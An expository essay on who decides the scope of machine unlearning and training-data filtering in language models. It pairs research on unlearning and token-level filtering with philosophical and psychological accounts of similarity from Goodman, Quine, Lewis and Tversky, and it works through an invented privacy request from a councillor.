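# Who decides what counts as the same knowledge when knowledge is removed from an AI model or restricted

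## What a removal request or a knowledge filter leaves undecided

Developers can keep chosen knowledge out of a large language model in two ways. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge, or at least no longer shows it. Data filtering removes text from the training data before the model learns from it. People ask for unlearning because a model repeats private details about them, and publishers and artists ask for it because a model reproduces their work. Developers also use both methods on their own initiative, for instance to keep a model from helping with weapons. In every case someone names a target, which may be a fact, a work, a topic or a capability. The scope of the removal is the target plus whatever else somebody treats as the same knowledge.

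A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts how a text continues. Training runs through trillions of words and gradually adjusts the function's parameters, which are numbers, until the predictions improve. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells the public that its models learn from relationships in information and "don't store data like a database". A hospital can erase one patient's row from a database, but a model has no such row. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of the fact that Biden is the US president, which appears in many wordings across news articles, books, text messages and blog posts. Each occurrence affects the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information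 inside a trained model. A developer can train a new model on data without it, but at today's sizes this is often too expensive to consider.

European legislators wrote the right to be forgotten, which prompted much of the early research, with ordinary records in mind. Liu notes that it was easy to act on when Google only had to drop links from its search index. OpenAI accepts a similar-looking request from anyone, with or without an account, to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. It asks for the details in question (a name, an email address, a phone number) and links to chats where they appeared. A separate OpenAI privacy document describes removing such data "from model outputs", so the request concerns what the model produces and need not change its parameters. The details and links are only examples of the information, and they do not settle what happens to a reply that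 gives the same information in other words or lets a reader work it out.

### Listed data and named knowledge

Some requests come with a list of training examples, and for these Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out a formal definition. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the forget set, the listed examples whose influence has to go. What remains, *D* without *F*, is the retain set *R*. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Write *P*(*R*) for the spread of models that training on *R* alone would give, and *P*′ for the spread that the unlearning procedure gives. The procedure succeeds if

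Dist(*P*′, *P*(*R*)) ≤ *τ*

for some chosen distance and some tolerance *τ*. Nobody has to ask what the examples in *F* mean. They are on the list, and the yardstick is a model that never saw them. Yoon and colleagues would like to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this task. Much of the field uses it more loosely, for almost anything that makes a model stop giving an answer, including training it to refuse.

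Other requests only name something, which leaves most of their scope undecided. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer who has to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" may cover the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. A ban on help with bomb-making may cover only step-by-step instructions or extend to ordinary chemistry. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat.

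Someone still has to make or collect examples for an unlearning algorithm to work on. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says that when a request concerns a person or other entity, the usual step is to build a set of related samples and treat that set as the request. A typical algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model does badly on this forget set and well on a retain set, which in this setting is also a sample that someone has picked.

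Deleting listed data can remove less knowledge than a request names, or more. A retrained model may still give the answer because the same information appeared in other texts that nobody listed, or because the model generalises from the data that remains. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then types in that person's address and demographics, and the model correctly guesses something about the person's health. Deletion can remove more than the request names if, for example, a developer trained a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use. Under the formal definition, the model must then lose whatever general skill came from those texts, and Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence.

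In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish under-forgetting, in which target knowledge comes back under another phrasing or through an indirect question, from over-forgetting, in which the model loses knowledge it should have kept. They point out that one can list the facts to forget but not the facts to retain, which are all the others the model has. Where the developer draws the line around what must stay also determines what must go. In their version of unlearning the Challenger disaster, a model should lose the fact that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff but keep the year of the shuttle's first flight. Someone else could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. A surviving fact counts as under-forgetting only if it was within the scope of the removal, so two evaluators with different scopes can interpret the same test result in opposite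 ways.

### A filter needs a boundary too

Filtering removes data before there is a model to repair, but someone still has to decide which texts fall under a named category of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic, which has filtered training text about weapons of mass destruction, says a practical reason to start early is that existing unlearning methods struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities.

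In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They counted neurology, virology, human physiology and medical genetics as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or cosmetic surgery. They based most of this boundary on the topics in the medical exams they used to test their models. They labelled a sample of text with help from larger models, then trained a small classifier on the labels to estimate the probability that each token (a word or a piece of a word) is medical. The new models learned nothing from tokens whose probability was above a threshold.

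Filtering worked for Rathi and Radford, whose largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. With the stricter version of the filter, an ordinary model would have needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing to do as well on medical text. But Rathi and Radford had to decide what counted as medicine. They included epilepsy and excluded depression, a division that doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "medicine". They also had to choose a threshold. They tried settings that removed anything from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and the more aggressive ones hurt performance more on non-medical text. The unit of comparison mattered too. A classifier that judged whole documents flagged 18% of them, but by the finer labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

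Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier is an easier-to-measure proxy. It picks out text about medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and some text does that without being about medicine. Accounts of filters in working models tend to be shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data "unnecessary for the training objective" among the removed material, and someone had to decide what was necessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, apparently better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and lists cost and filtering errors among the difficulties.

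### One request and seven candidates

An invented case makes the problem small enough to inspect. Ana Ruiz is a councillor. She asks a developer to remove from its model the fact that councillor Ana Ruiz was treated for epilepsy in 2019. The developer has to decide about seven candidates:

1. a paraphrase, such as "In 2019 Councillor Ruiz received care for her epilepsy";
2. the question "Which councillor was treated for epilepsy in 2019?";
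3. two facts, that Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6 and that ward 6 treats only epilepsy;
4. Ruiz's election in 2021;
5. another person's epilepsy treatment in 2019;
6. a general fact about epilepsy, for instance that it causes seizures;
7. a novelist whose name is also Ana Ruiz.

Most readers will decide quickly whether some of the seven things must be removed and hesitate over others, probably the ward facts, since neither mentions Ruiz and epilepsy together and patients may need to know what ward 6 is for. These quick decisions do not supply a rule, which a developer needs because a real model can produce far more than seven things that bear on Ruiz or on epilepsy.

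### Four choices in one formula

Such a rule has a general form. Write *t* for the target, *x* for any candidate, *r* for the respect in which one compares them (the person, say, or the subject) and *θ* for a threshold:

Scope(*t*) = { *x* : *s*(*x*, *t*, *r*) ≥ *θ* }

The scope contains every item whose similarity to the target in respect *r*, as measured by *s*, is at least *θ*. Such a rule is a standard of sameness. It can also be a yes-or-no test, in which case *s* is either 1 or 0.

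Someone has to choose the measure *s*. It could count shared words, measure how close the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) are, use a human judge's verdict, or test whether a reader could infer the target from *x*. A developer who searches the training data for the texts behind a request has the same options.

The developer's choice of the respect *r* can reorder the whole list. Comparing by person puts Ruiz's election close to the target and the stranger's treatment far from it, while comparing by illness reverses that order. Comparing by the letters of the name puts the novelist near the top.

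Even after someone chooses a similarity measure and the respect in which to compare items, they still have to set the threshold *θ*, which determines how similar an item must be to count as the same knowledge. Lowering it catches more paraphrases, but also more material that should be kept. No threshold avoids both missing some items and catching others by mistake unless the measure scores every item that should be caught above every item that should be kept.

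A measure of text cannot compare *x* with a fact directly, so it needs reference examples, which are texts that stand for the fact. These are easy to overlook because *t* looks like a given. Ruiz might submit the bare sentence, a newspaper paragraph that also mentions her election, or links to a few chats. If the newspaper paragraph is the reference, the measure places her election closer to the target, even though her request has not changed.

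*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) attributes a loss of control in earlier methods partly to the lack of a specified scope, and proposes that the unlearning target state explicitly what is in scope and what is not. But the prompt that generates those targets has a slot for the name of the unlearning task and an instruction to prevent content "within" it, so the language model that answers the prompt decides what the task covers.

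### What "semantically equivalent" covers

A formal definition can pass over these choices and still look complete. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, want forget sets that cover a piece of information and not just one wording of it. The aim is sensible, since a model that has unlearned fixed question templates may still answer paraphrases. They start from a "real" forget set, the matching texts in the training data *D*. For a single statement *q* these are the texts identical to *q*. For a domain such as Harry Potter they are the texts that an indicator function assigns to the domain. The "ideal" forget set then adds equivalents from outside the training data:

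*F*(ideal) = *F*(real) ∪ { *x*′ ∉ *D* : *x*′ ~ *x* for some *x* in *F*(real) }

Everything here is exact except the symbol ~. Xu and colleagues explain it as semantic equivalence and give two examples, "paraphrases or logical entailments", but don't define it. This one symbol covers the measure of similarity, the respect in which things are compared, and the threshold for counting them as the same. The reference examples are in *F*(real).

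The two examples, paraphrase and entailment, are different kinds of relation. If one sentence paraphrases another, the second also paraphrases the first, but entailment can hold in only one direction. "Ruiz was treated for epilepsy in 2019" entails that she was alive in 2019, which hardly anyone would call the same information. Although the ward facts together point to the target, the target entails neither of them, so on this reading they would stay. The question in candidate 2 is hard to class as either a paraphrase or an entailment because it asserts nothing. A smaller problem is that the definition for single statements, taken literally, omits a paraphrase already in the training data, since it is neither identical to *q* nor outside *D*, though Xu and colleagues can't have meant that.

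For single statements, Xu and colleagues use generated rephrasings in place of ~. They prompt the model to rephrase each statement from another perspective or in another style while preserving its meaning, and they add every output to a set. They turn the set into embeddings, compute how varied it is, and stop once further samples change that figure by less than 0.001. This threshold does not test whether any variant means the same as the original, and a prompt to rephrase is unlikely to yield the ward facts.

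The more varied sets did help. On a benchmark about invented authors, one unlearning method's score rose from 0.08 to 0.92, though two others rose only from 0.27 to 0.33 and from 0.77 to 0.79. The score measures how closely the model matches a reference model without the forgotten authors. For whole domains, Xu and colleagues also checked whether their synthetic texts were on topic. They acknowledge that they had no ideal forget set for comparison, so they measured each text's distance from the domain's name on a two-dimensional map of embeddings. By this measure, their synthetic Harry Potter texts were more relevant to Harry Potter than the novels themselves, with a distance of 14.94 compared with 36.44 for the novels.

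## Goodman's argument that similarity needs a stated respect

The undefined symbol ~ in Xu and colleagues' definition stands for similarity, which philosophers were arguing about long before language models existed. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known attack on it in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), where he calls it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He objects to philosophers who use likeness to explain why things belong together, though he doesn't deny that some things are alike. His reason is that the likeness, once specified, tends to be whatever grouped the things in the first place.

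Some of Goodman's strictures are about sameness itself. Marks that count as the letter *a* don't always look more like each other than like other letters, since a handwritten *a* can look more like a *d* than like a capital *A*. Some people had proposed that marks of the same letter only have to be alike in one respect, their topology, which is roughly how many holes and separate pieces a shape has. Goodman answers with a mark that readers take for a *B* although it has the topology of an *O*. The best he can offer is that all *a*'s are alike in being *a*'s, which only repeats that they are *a*'s.

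Goodman extends the point to events. Two performances of a Beethoven symphony may sound very different, but they are performances of the same work because both comply with the score. When scientists repeat an experiment, the theory under test determines which differences between the two occasions matter. For ordinary actions, which differences matter depends on people's purposes, so someone told "Do that again" after swatting a fly may have to ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. A publisher who wants a novel removed from a model can use the printed text as something close to a score, at least for word-for-word copying, but a request that names only a topic provides no such standard.

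Another of Goodman's strictures is that every two members of a group can be alike without all of them sharing a quality. For example, one disc may be half red and half blue, a second half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Every two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Goodman was mainly arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct the qualities of things from only a relation of likeness between experiences. The same problem can arise when someone assembles a forget set by comparing texts two at a time. Every pair may have something in common even though no fact or subject is common to all the texts, and then nobody can work out from the set what the target was.

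### Counting shared properties

Goodman's last and most general objection is to defining similarity by shared properties. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, since even a teaspoon and the Eiffel Tower are both smaller than the Moon. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Goodman argues that counting shared properties doesn't show which pairs are more alike either, because every pair shares exactly the same number.

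Satosi Watanabe derived the same result in 1969. It is usually called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. An example with a green square, a red square and a red circle shows why. If a property is just the class of things that have it, each of the three objects is either in a class or out of it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

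| Class, in words | Green square | Red square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangular | no | no | no |
| green | yes | no | no |
| red and square | no | yes | no |
| round | no | no | yes |
| square | yes | yes | no |
| red | no | yes | yes |
| green or round | yes | no | yes |
| coloured | yes | yes | yes |

Each pair of objects shares two of the eight classes. The two squares are both in "square" and "coloured", and the two red things are both in "red" and "coloured". The green square and the red circle, which seem to have the least in common, are both in "green or round" and "coloured".

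The proof for any number of objects *n* is just as short. To make up a class, one decides for each object whether it is in or out, so there are 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains both *a* and *b* leaves no choice about those two and a free choice about the other *n* − 2, so *a* and *b* share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. The number depends on how many objects there are and not on which two one picks. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of 1,024 classes. (Goodman leaves out the empty class and so has a total of seven for three objects, but the number that each pair shares stays the same.)

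It is hard to say in purely logical terms what is wrong with "green or round", though most people who look at the table will want to strike it out as a trick. Call an object *matched* if it is both green and square, or neither. The green square and the red circle are matched and the red square is not, so "matched" describes the same class as "green or round". To someone who grew up with the words "green" and "matched" but no word for squares, "square" would be the contrived combination, because they would have to define it as "both green and matched, or neither".

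So the tie breaks only when someone gives the classes unequal weight. Let "coloured" count 1, "square" count *s*, "red" count *r* and "green or round" count *g*. The similarity of each pair is then:

- green square and red square: 1 + *s*
- red square and red circle: 1 + *r*
- green square and red circle: 1 + *g*

If all the weights are 1, every pair scores 2. Setting *g* to 0 makes the green square and the red circle the least similar pair, as most people would want. The other two pairs still tie until someone decides whether colour matters more than shape, and a suitable choice of the three weights can produce any ranking.

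The theorem shows that any measure that ranks one candidate closer to the target than another gives some properties more weight than others, even if its designers never wrote down which. It does not show that all rankings are equally good, and nobody who compares two texts counts every class they belong to.

### Who is comparing, and for what

Goodman argues that counting only important properties, or adding up their importance, does not solve the problem, because importance changes with every shift of context and interest. At an airport check-in, an onlooker may sort the baggage by shape, colour and make, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and ownership. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red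 liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person will group it with the plain water.

A thing moves only relative to something else, so physicists state a frame of reference to complete the claim that it moves. Goodman thinks similarity has a worse problem, because stating the property that two things share makes the word "similar" superfluous. One could just say that both things have the property. If a developer decides that a removal covers every text that gives a patient's diagnosis, the developer can test for that without asking whether the texts are similar.

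Naming a respect does not always settle whether two things are similar. Suitcases that weigh 20 and 20.1 kilograms are alike in weight, but they do not have exactly the same weight. When a respect comes in degrees, someone must still choose a measure and a threshold. Goodman finds a further choice in such cases, using the example of pitch. Musicians have reason to say that middle C is more like the D next to it, which is closer in frequency, but also reason to say that it is more like the C an octave above. Goodman does allow that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of, say, colours, the maps have a good claim to serve as a standard. He adds that they create a measure of similarity at least as much as they record one. The same would be true of a scoring scheme that a committee fixed for "same subject".

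### Grue

Goodman had already found this problem with prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, where he invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but an emerald first dug up in 2051 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

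Saying that future emeralds will be like past ones does not help, because they will resemble past ones in one way if they are green and in another if they are blue. The *Strictures* make the same point with a graph. Data points that lie on a straight line also lie on countless curves, and whatever value comes next will fit one of those curves.

"Grue" mentions a date and "green" doesn't, but only for a speaker who starts from "green" and "blue". Suppose a second word, "bleen", applies to things first examined before 2050 if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue if first examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" mentions a date. Goodman's own solution relies on habit, since people have long made predictions with "green" and never with "grue". In the *Strictures* he suspects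 that such practice gives people some of their standards of similarity, and not the other way round.

A list of examples also fails to specify which similarity matters. Fifty sentences about the plots of Stephen King's novels are all about King, popular fiction and books published before the list was made. An unlearning method that generalises from these sentences will follow some such pattern, but the list does not determine which one.

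### Letting science choose

The philosopher W. V. Quine took up the puzzle in his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided and not just how people sort it. Quine's answer to the grue puzzle is that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green, and that predictions work for kinds of similar things. This answer depends entirely on similarity, but Quine found something "logically repugnant" about that notion (quoted in Mormann, *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis*). He explained where our sense of similarity comes from without defining it. Humans are born with it, and natural selection presumably shaped it, since it leads to reasonably successful expectations. Quine then describes a long development away from this "animal sense of similarity" towards one that scientific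 theory determines (reprinted by Evolving Thoughts in *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* traces this development through Quine's examples. People are born ready to sort things by colour, but colour matters little in physics. Chemists come to compare samples by matching their molecules, and biologists come to compare organisms by their common ancestors or, better, by their genes. One organism is then more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more gene variants with the second. At that stage scientists count identical parts and no longer need a general notion of similarity, which Quine expected to disappear from each science as it matured.

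This is the most promising reply to Goodman so far, because it states the respects in which things should be similar and justifies them by the fact that they support correct explanations and predictions. Khalidi gives the example of vertebrates. Biologists first grouped these animals by their backbones, later came to think that common descent mattered more, and now include some animals that have no backbone. They changed the standard because they learned something about animals, so the change was not arbitrary.

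Still, Bengoetxea (2005) argues from a case in synthetic chemistry that even a mature science keeps using similarity, if we consider what chemists do as well as their theories. Khalidi's objection matters more for the choice of a scope. Khalidi argues that scientific categories replace everyday ones when both serve roughly the same purpose, but that there is no reason to expect this when the purposes differ. Purpose also affects classification within science. John Stuart Mill, whom Khalidi discusses, pointed out that a zoologist sorts fossils into the families of living species, while a geologist sorts them by the period of the rocks.

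Applying Quine's proposal to knowledge would require a science that does for facts what genetics does for organisms, but facts have no molecules to match. Even if researchers agreed on units of knowledge and could count how many two texts share, that science would have been built for explanation and prediction, whereas people ask for removal for reasons such as privacy, copyright or safety. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI requires people to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and he put this one among those to evade. That was reasonable advice for someone who wants a machine to learn, but a developer who removes knowledge cannot follow it, because every removal sets a boundary between what is removed and what is kept.

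### Exact measures of a similarity already chosen

Later writers have rejected the idea that similarity is too slippery for exact treatment. Quine called the notion "alien to logic and set theory", and Mormann replies by analysing it with ordinary mathematics. Let *S* be a set of items and ~ a relation on it with two properties: every item is similar to itself, and if *x* is similar to *y* then *y* is similar to *x*. One can draw the items as dots and join the similar ones with lines. The neighbourhood of an item is everything similar to it:

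co(*x*) = { *y* : *x* ~ *y* }

If *x* is the target, this is the scope under a yes-or-no standard of sameness. In one of Mormann's diagrams there are seven items. Item 1 is similar only to itself and item 2, while item 2 is also similar to 3 and 4. Similarity is therefore not transitive, since 1 is similar to 2 and 2 to 3, but 1 is not similar to 3. A developer who removed everything similar to item 1 would remove two items. If the developer then kept removing everything similar to the items already removed, all seven would eventually go, because the lines connect the whole diagram.

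That is useful to know before writing a rule for building forget sets. But Mormann's mathematics applies only after somebody has decided which texts count as similar. It works equally well whether those are texts about the same person or texts of the same length.

Mormann thinks philosophers dismissed similarity too hastily and refers readers to a survey by Decock and Douven (2011), *Similarity After Goodman*. The defence of similarity runs roughly as follows. Goodman's examples damage an old model in which every object has one fixed place in one space and similarity is nearness in that space. Nothing in that model can be adjusted when the pilot, rather than the passenger, makes the comparison. Newer accounts can be adjusted, and they give a definite degree of similarity for any given context. One is the psychologist Amos Tversky's, which weighs the features that two things share against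 those that only one of them has. The defence also holds that Goodman's counting argument assumes every class of things is a property, and that one can drop this assumption if the context determines which properties matter.

This seems right, and it answers the charge that similarity is useless. But it relies on context to settle which respect matters. The pilot, the passenger and the onlooker at the airport each have a clear context for comparing the baggage, and no formula determines whose context applies. A removal request can involve at least as many parties: the person who makes it, the developer who carries it out, and users who want to keep asking about related things.

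The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has worked out the geometrical version in most detail. He uses separate conceptual spaces for colour, time, taste, shape and so on, rather than one space for all comparisons, and the context determines which ones apply. He treats a natural property as a convex region of such a space, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Picking a typical example of each category and assigning every other point to the nearest example produces convex regions. On a line with typical examples at 0 and 10, the boundary falls at 5.

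This gives a principled objection to grue. On a graph with colour on one axis and the time of first examination on the other, grue things occupy the green part before 2050 and the blue part after it. A straight line between the two parts can pass through blue-green, which lies outside both, so the region is not convex. The objection depends on the choice of axes, however. If the first axis ran from grue to bleen, green would be the non-convex region. Human colour vision, which experiments can map, gives a good reason to prefer the usual axis.

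Nobody has a comparable map of facts, with dimensions that people or laboratories agree on. Embeddings place texts in a space, and developers can tie them to a stated condition, but someone has to choose that condition. Someone also has to choose the typical examples that define the categories. If these are at 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5. Moving the second example to 12 shifts the boundary to 6, and every point between 5 and 6 changes category. Points on either side of a boundary also fall into different categories however close they are, as 4.9 and 5.1 do when the boundary is at 5, so removal by category would treat them differently from removal by distance.

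### Are some properties better than others?

Another reply is to reject the premise that all classes deserve equal treatment. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) accepts Goodman's counting argument. If every class of things is a property, any two things share infinitely many properties, whether they are exact duplicates or utterly unlike. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Lewis concludes that a small minority of properties must be natural, and that sharing these makes things resemble each other and gives them their causal powers. He leaves open how best to account for the distinction between natural properties and the rest. One might accept universals, repeatable entities that are literally present in each thing that has them, as the philosopher David Armstrong does. One might instead take it as a basic fact that some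 classes are natural, or start from objective resemblance among things.

On this view, "green or round" is a less natural property than "square", regardless of which words someone learns first. Naturalness comes in degrees. Physics discovers the most natural properties, and other properties are more natural the fewer steps it takes to define them from those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* sets out this proposal and calls it an entirely open question whether it succeeds.

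If some respects are more natural than others, Lewis has a reason to throw out the freakish ones, which no counting argument can supply. A developer could ignore the fact that two texts are both either about epilepsy or written on a Tuesday. But the respects people disagree about are not freakish, and the ones that matter most for removal are not especially natural. Lewis lists "owned by Fred" along with "grue" among the candidates that Armstrong's theory would reject as universals, yet a copyright request depends on whether a text belongs to Fred. Being about a particular councillor ranks no higher, since defining it in terms of physics would take a very long definition. A ranking by naturalness might put chemical structure above any of these, which would suit a chemist but be irrelevant to a person who wants privacy.

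Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, describes Goodman's position in a way that fits such cases better. Some kinds are relevant for particular purposes, and nothing more general is available. Philosophers tend to reserve the word "natural" for kinds they find fundamental, but polymer science and forestry also have kinds, suited to the work people do there. Hacking's examples mean that one has to know the purpose to tell a good grouping from a bad one. The choice is still not a matter of taste, because a forester who groups trees badly will manage a forest badly.

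The target and the seven candidates in the Ruiz case make eight items. If every class of these items counts equally, the target shares 64 classes with the paraphrase and 64 with the novelist who has Ruiz's name. Lewis could discount the unnatural classes and Gärdenfors could measure distances, but someone would still have to choose whether to compare the items by person or by illness. If the purpose is to protect Ruiz's medical privacy, neither respect is enough alone, and the developer has to check whether each candidate reveals her treatment.

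## Tversky's account of how people judge similarity

Goodman argued from invented cases, such as the pilot and the passenger who compare the same baggage differently. Psychologists can test how people compare things, and the best-known tests are Amos Tversky's. When he published *Features of Similarity* (1977), almost all his colleagues represented objects as points in a space, with objects that people found alike placed close together. Embeddings use the same idea. Tversky objected to this approach because distances obey certain rules, and he argued that people's judgements of similarity often break them.

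### Three rules that distances obey

Write δ(*a*,*b*) for the distance from *a* to *b*. Anything that deserves the name of distance satisfies three axioms:

- Minimality: δ(*a*,*b*) ≥ δ(*a*,*a*) = 0. Every object is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer.
- Symmetry: δ(*a*,*b*) = δ(*b*,*a*). The way there is as long as the way back.
- The triangle inequality: δ(*a*,*b*) + δ(*b*,*c*) ≥ δ(*a*,*c*). A detour through *b* is never shorter than the direct route.

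Psychologists often measure similarity by how readily people confuse two things, and results on that measure conflict with minimality, even though the axiom seems undeniable. Minimality implies that people should recognise any two identical items as "the same" equally often, but they don't. In some recognition experiments, people even mistook an object for a different one more often than they identified it correctly. Tversky called minimality only "somewhat problematic" and concentrated on symmetry. Minimality matters least of the three axioms for knowledge removal, since any sensible rule puts the target within its own scope.

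### Is China as much like North Korea as North Korea is like China?

To test whether similarity judgments are symmetric, Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati put together 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. One group of Israeli students confirmed which country in each pair was more prominent. Another 69 students then chose between two sentences that compared the countries in opposite orders. For all 21 pairs, most of them preferred the sentence that put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea."

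That could be a habit of speech, so two further groups of 77 students rated how similar the countries were on a scale from 1 to 20. Both groups rated the same pairs, but one group saw each pair in reverse order. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred times). The gap was small, and Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* puts it at 0.42 of a point. North Korea's similarity to China averaged just over 14, while China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.13. A few pairs went the other way. For example, the students rated Japan's similarity to the Philippines slightly higher than the Philippines' similarity to Japan.

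Tversky found the same pattern in tasks that didn't require people to interpret the word "similar". In one experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up in turn and said whether they were identical. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky also reanalyzed 1957 data in which 598 people had compared Morse code signals. Of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people confused the two more often with the shorter signal first in 336 cases, and with the longer one first in 181.

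The asymmetry is real but small, amounting to a few percentage points or a fraction of a rating point. Tversky and Gati acknowledged this, comparing symmetry to plane geometry, which surveyors use for short distances although they know the earth is round.

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example adapted from the psychologist William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and in 1977 Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia is therefore greater than the other two dissimilarities combined, which the inequality does not allow.

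Tversky presented this as a reason for doubt, not a refutation, because ordinary ratings can't refute the inequality. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities at 2, 3 and 9. The inequality fails because 2 + 3 is less than 9. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so a defender of the inequality may add 4 to every rating. The ratings become 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality holds because 6 + 7 = 13.

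In 1982, Tversky and Gati's *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* ruled out saving the triangle inequality by adding a constant to every distance. It did so by assuming that distances add up along a single dimension. If *b* lies between *a* and *c*, the distances from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* must sum exactly to the distance from *a* to *c*, and adding a constant to all three would break that equality. Tversky and Gati then tested things that vary on two separate dimensions, including house plants, parallelograms, drawn faces and histograms. People judged things that differed on both dimensions to be more dissimilar than their differences on each dimension allowed. The explanation Tversky and Gati favoured is that sharing an identical feature, such as the same pot, makes two plants seem more alike than any distance would, and plants that differ in both pot and leaves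 lose this extra similarity.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, point out that psychologists mostly ask about similarity and not dissimilarity, and that nobody had worked out what the inequality requires there. They used a widely accepted law from the psychologist Roger Shepard, by which similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

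Sim(*a*,*b*) = e^(−δ(*a*,*b*))

Similarity then runs from 0 to 1. Since distances add in the triangle inequality, similarities multiply:

Sim(*a*,*c*) ≥ Sim(*a*,*b*) × Sim(*b*,*c*)

Yearsley and colleagues tested the rule that if Jamaica is 0.8 similar to Cuba and Cuba is 0.7 similar to Russia, Jamaica must be at least 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) similar to Russia. They asked 431 people online to rate either 19 sets of three countries or 21 sets of three other things, such as a razor, a knife and a fork. They allowed for 25% of people breaking the rule by chance. In fact, 41.4% broke it for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59.4% broke it for the razor, knife and fork. People broke the rule significantly more often than chance on 4 of the 19 country sets and 10 of the 21 others. When answers that made a violation impossible were left out, the result for countries no longer differed significantly from chance,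 but the result for the other things still did. Yearsley and colleagues had also picked sets that seemed likely to break the rule, so they claim only that violations sometimes happen.

A developer who keeps adding whatever is similar to the items already caught can drift away from the target, as Mormann's diagram illustrates, even if people's judgments always obey the inequality. With a threshold of 0.8 at each step, the inequality guarantees a similarity to the target of at least 0.8 after one step, but only 0.64 after two, 0.51 after three and 0.33 after five. Such a chain could lead from Ana Ruiz's epilepsy treatment to the fact that ward 6 treats only epilepsy, then to the ward's visiting hours, then to the hospital car park. Because people sometimes violate the inequality, even this falling minimum isn't guaranteed. The developer can prevent this drift by comparing every candidate only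 with the target.

### The contrast model

In place of distance, Tversky proposed that people match features. He called the result the contrast model:

*S*(*a*,*b*) = *θf*(*A*∩*B*) − *αf*(*A*−*B*) − *βf*(*B*−*A*)

*S*(*a*,*b*) is the similarity of *a* to *b*. Here *a* is the subject of the comparison, and *b* is what we compare it with, which Tversky called the referent. *A* and *B* are the sets of features of *a* and *b*. *A*∩*B* contains the features *a* and *b* share, *A*−*B* those that only *a* has, and *B*−*A* those that only *b* has.

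The function *f* weights each set of features by how much they stand out. A feature may stand out because it is intense, frequent, familiar or informative. By Watanabe's theorem, every ranking of similarity needs unequal weights, and *f* provides these. The non-negative numbers *θ*, *α* and *β* express how much the task makes people attend to each of the three sets. Only shared features count when *θ* = 1 and *α* = *β* = 0, and only differences count when *θ* = 0 and *α* = *β* = 1.

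Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. He assumed that similarity depends only on the three sets, that it rises when two things gain a common feature and falls when one gains a feature of its own, and that the joint effect of any two sets doesn't depend on the third. Together with two further technical conditions, these assumptions imply that some scale of this form reproduces the whole ranking.

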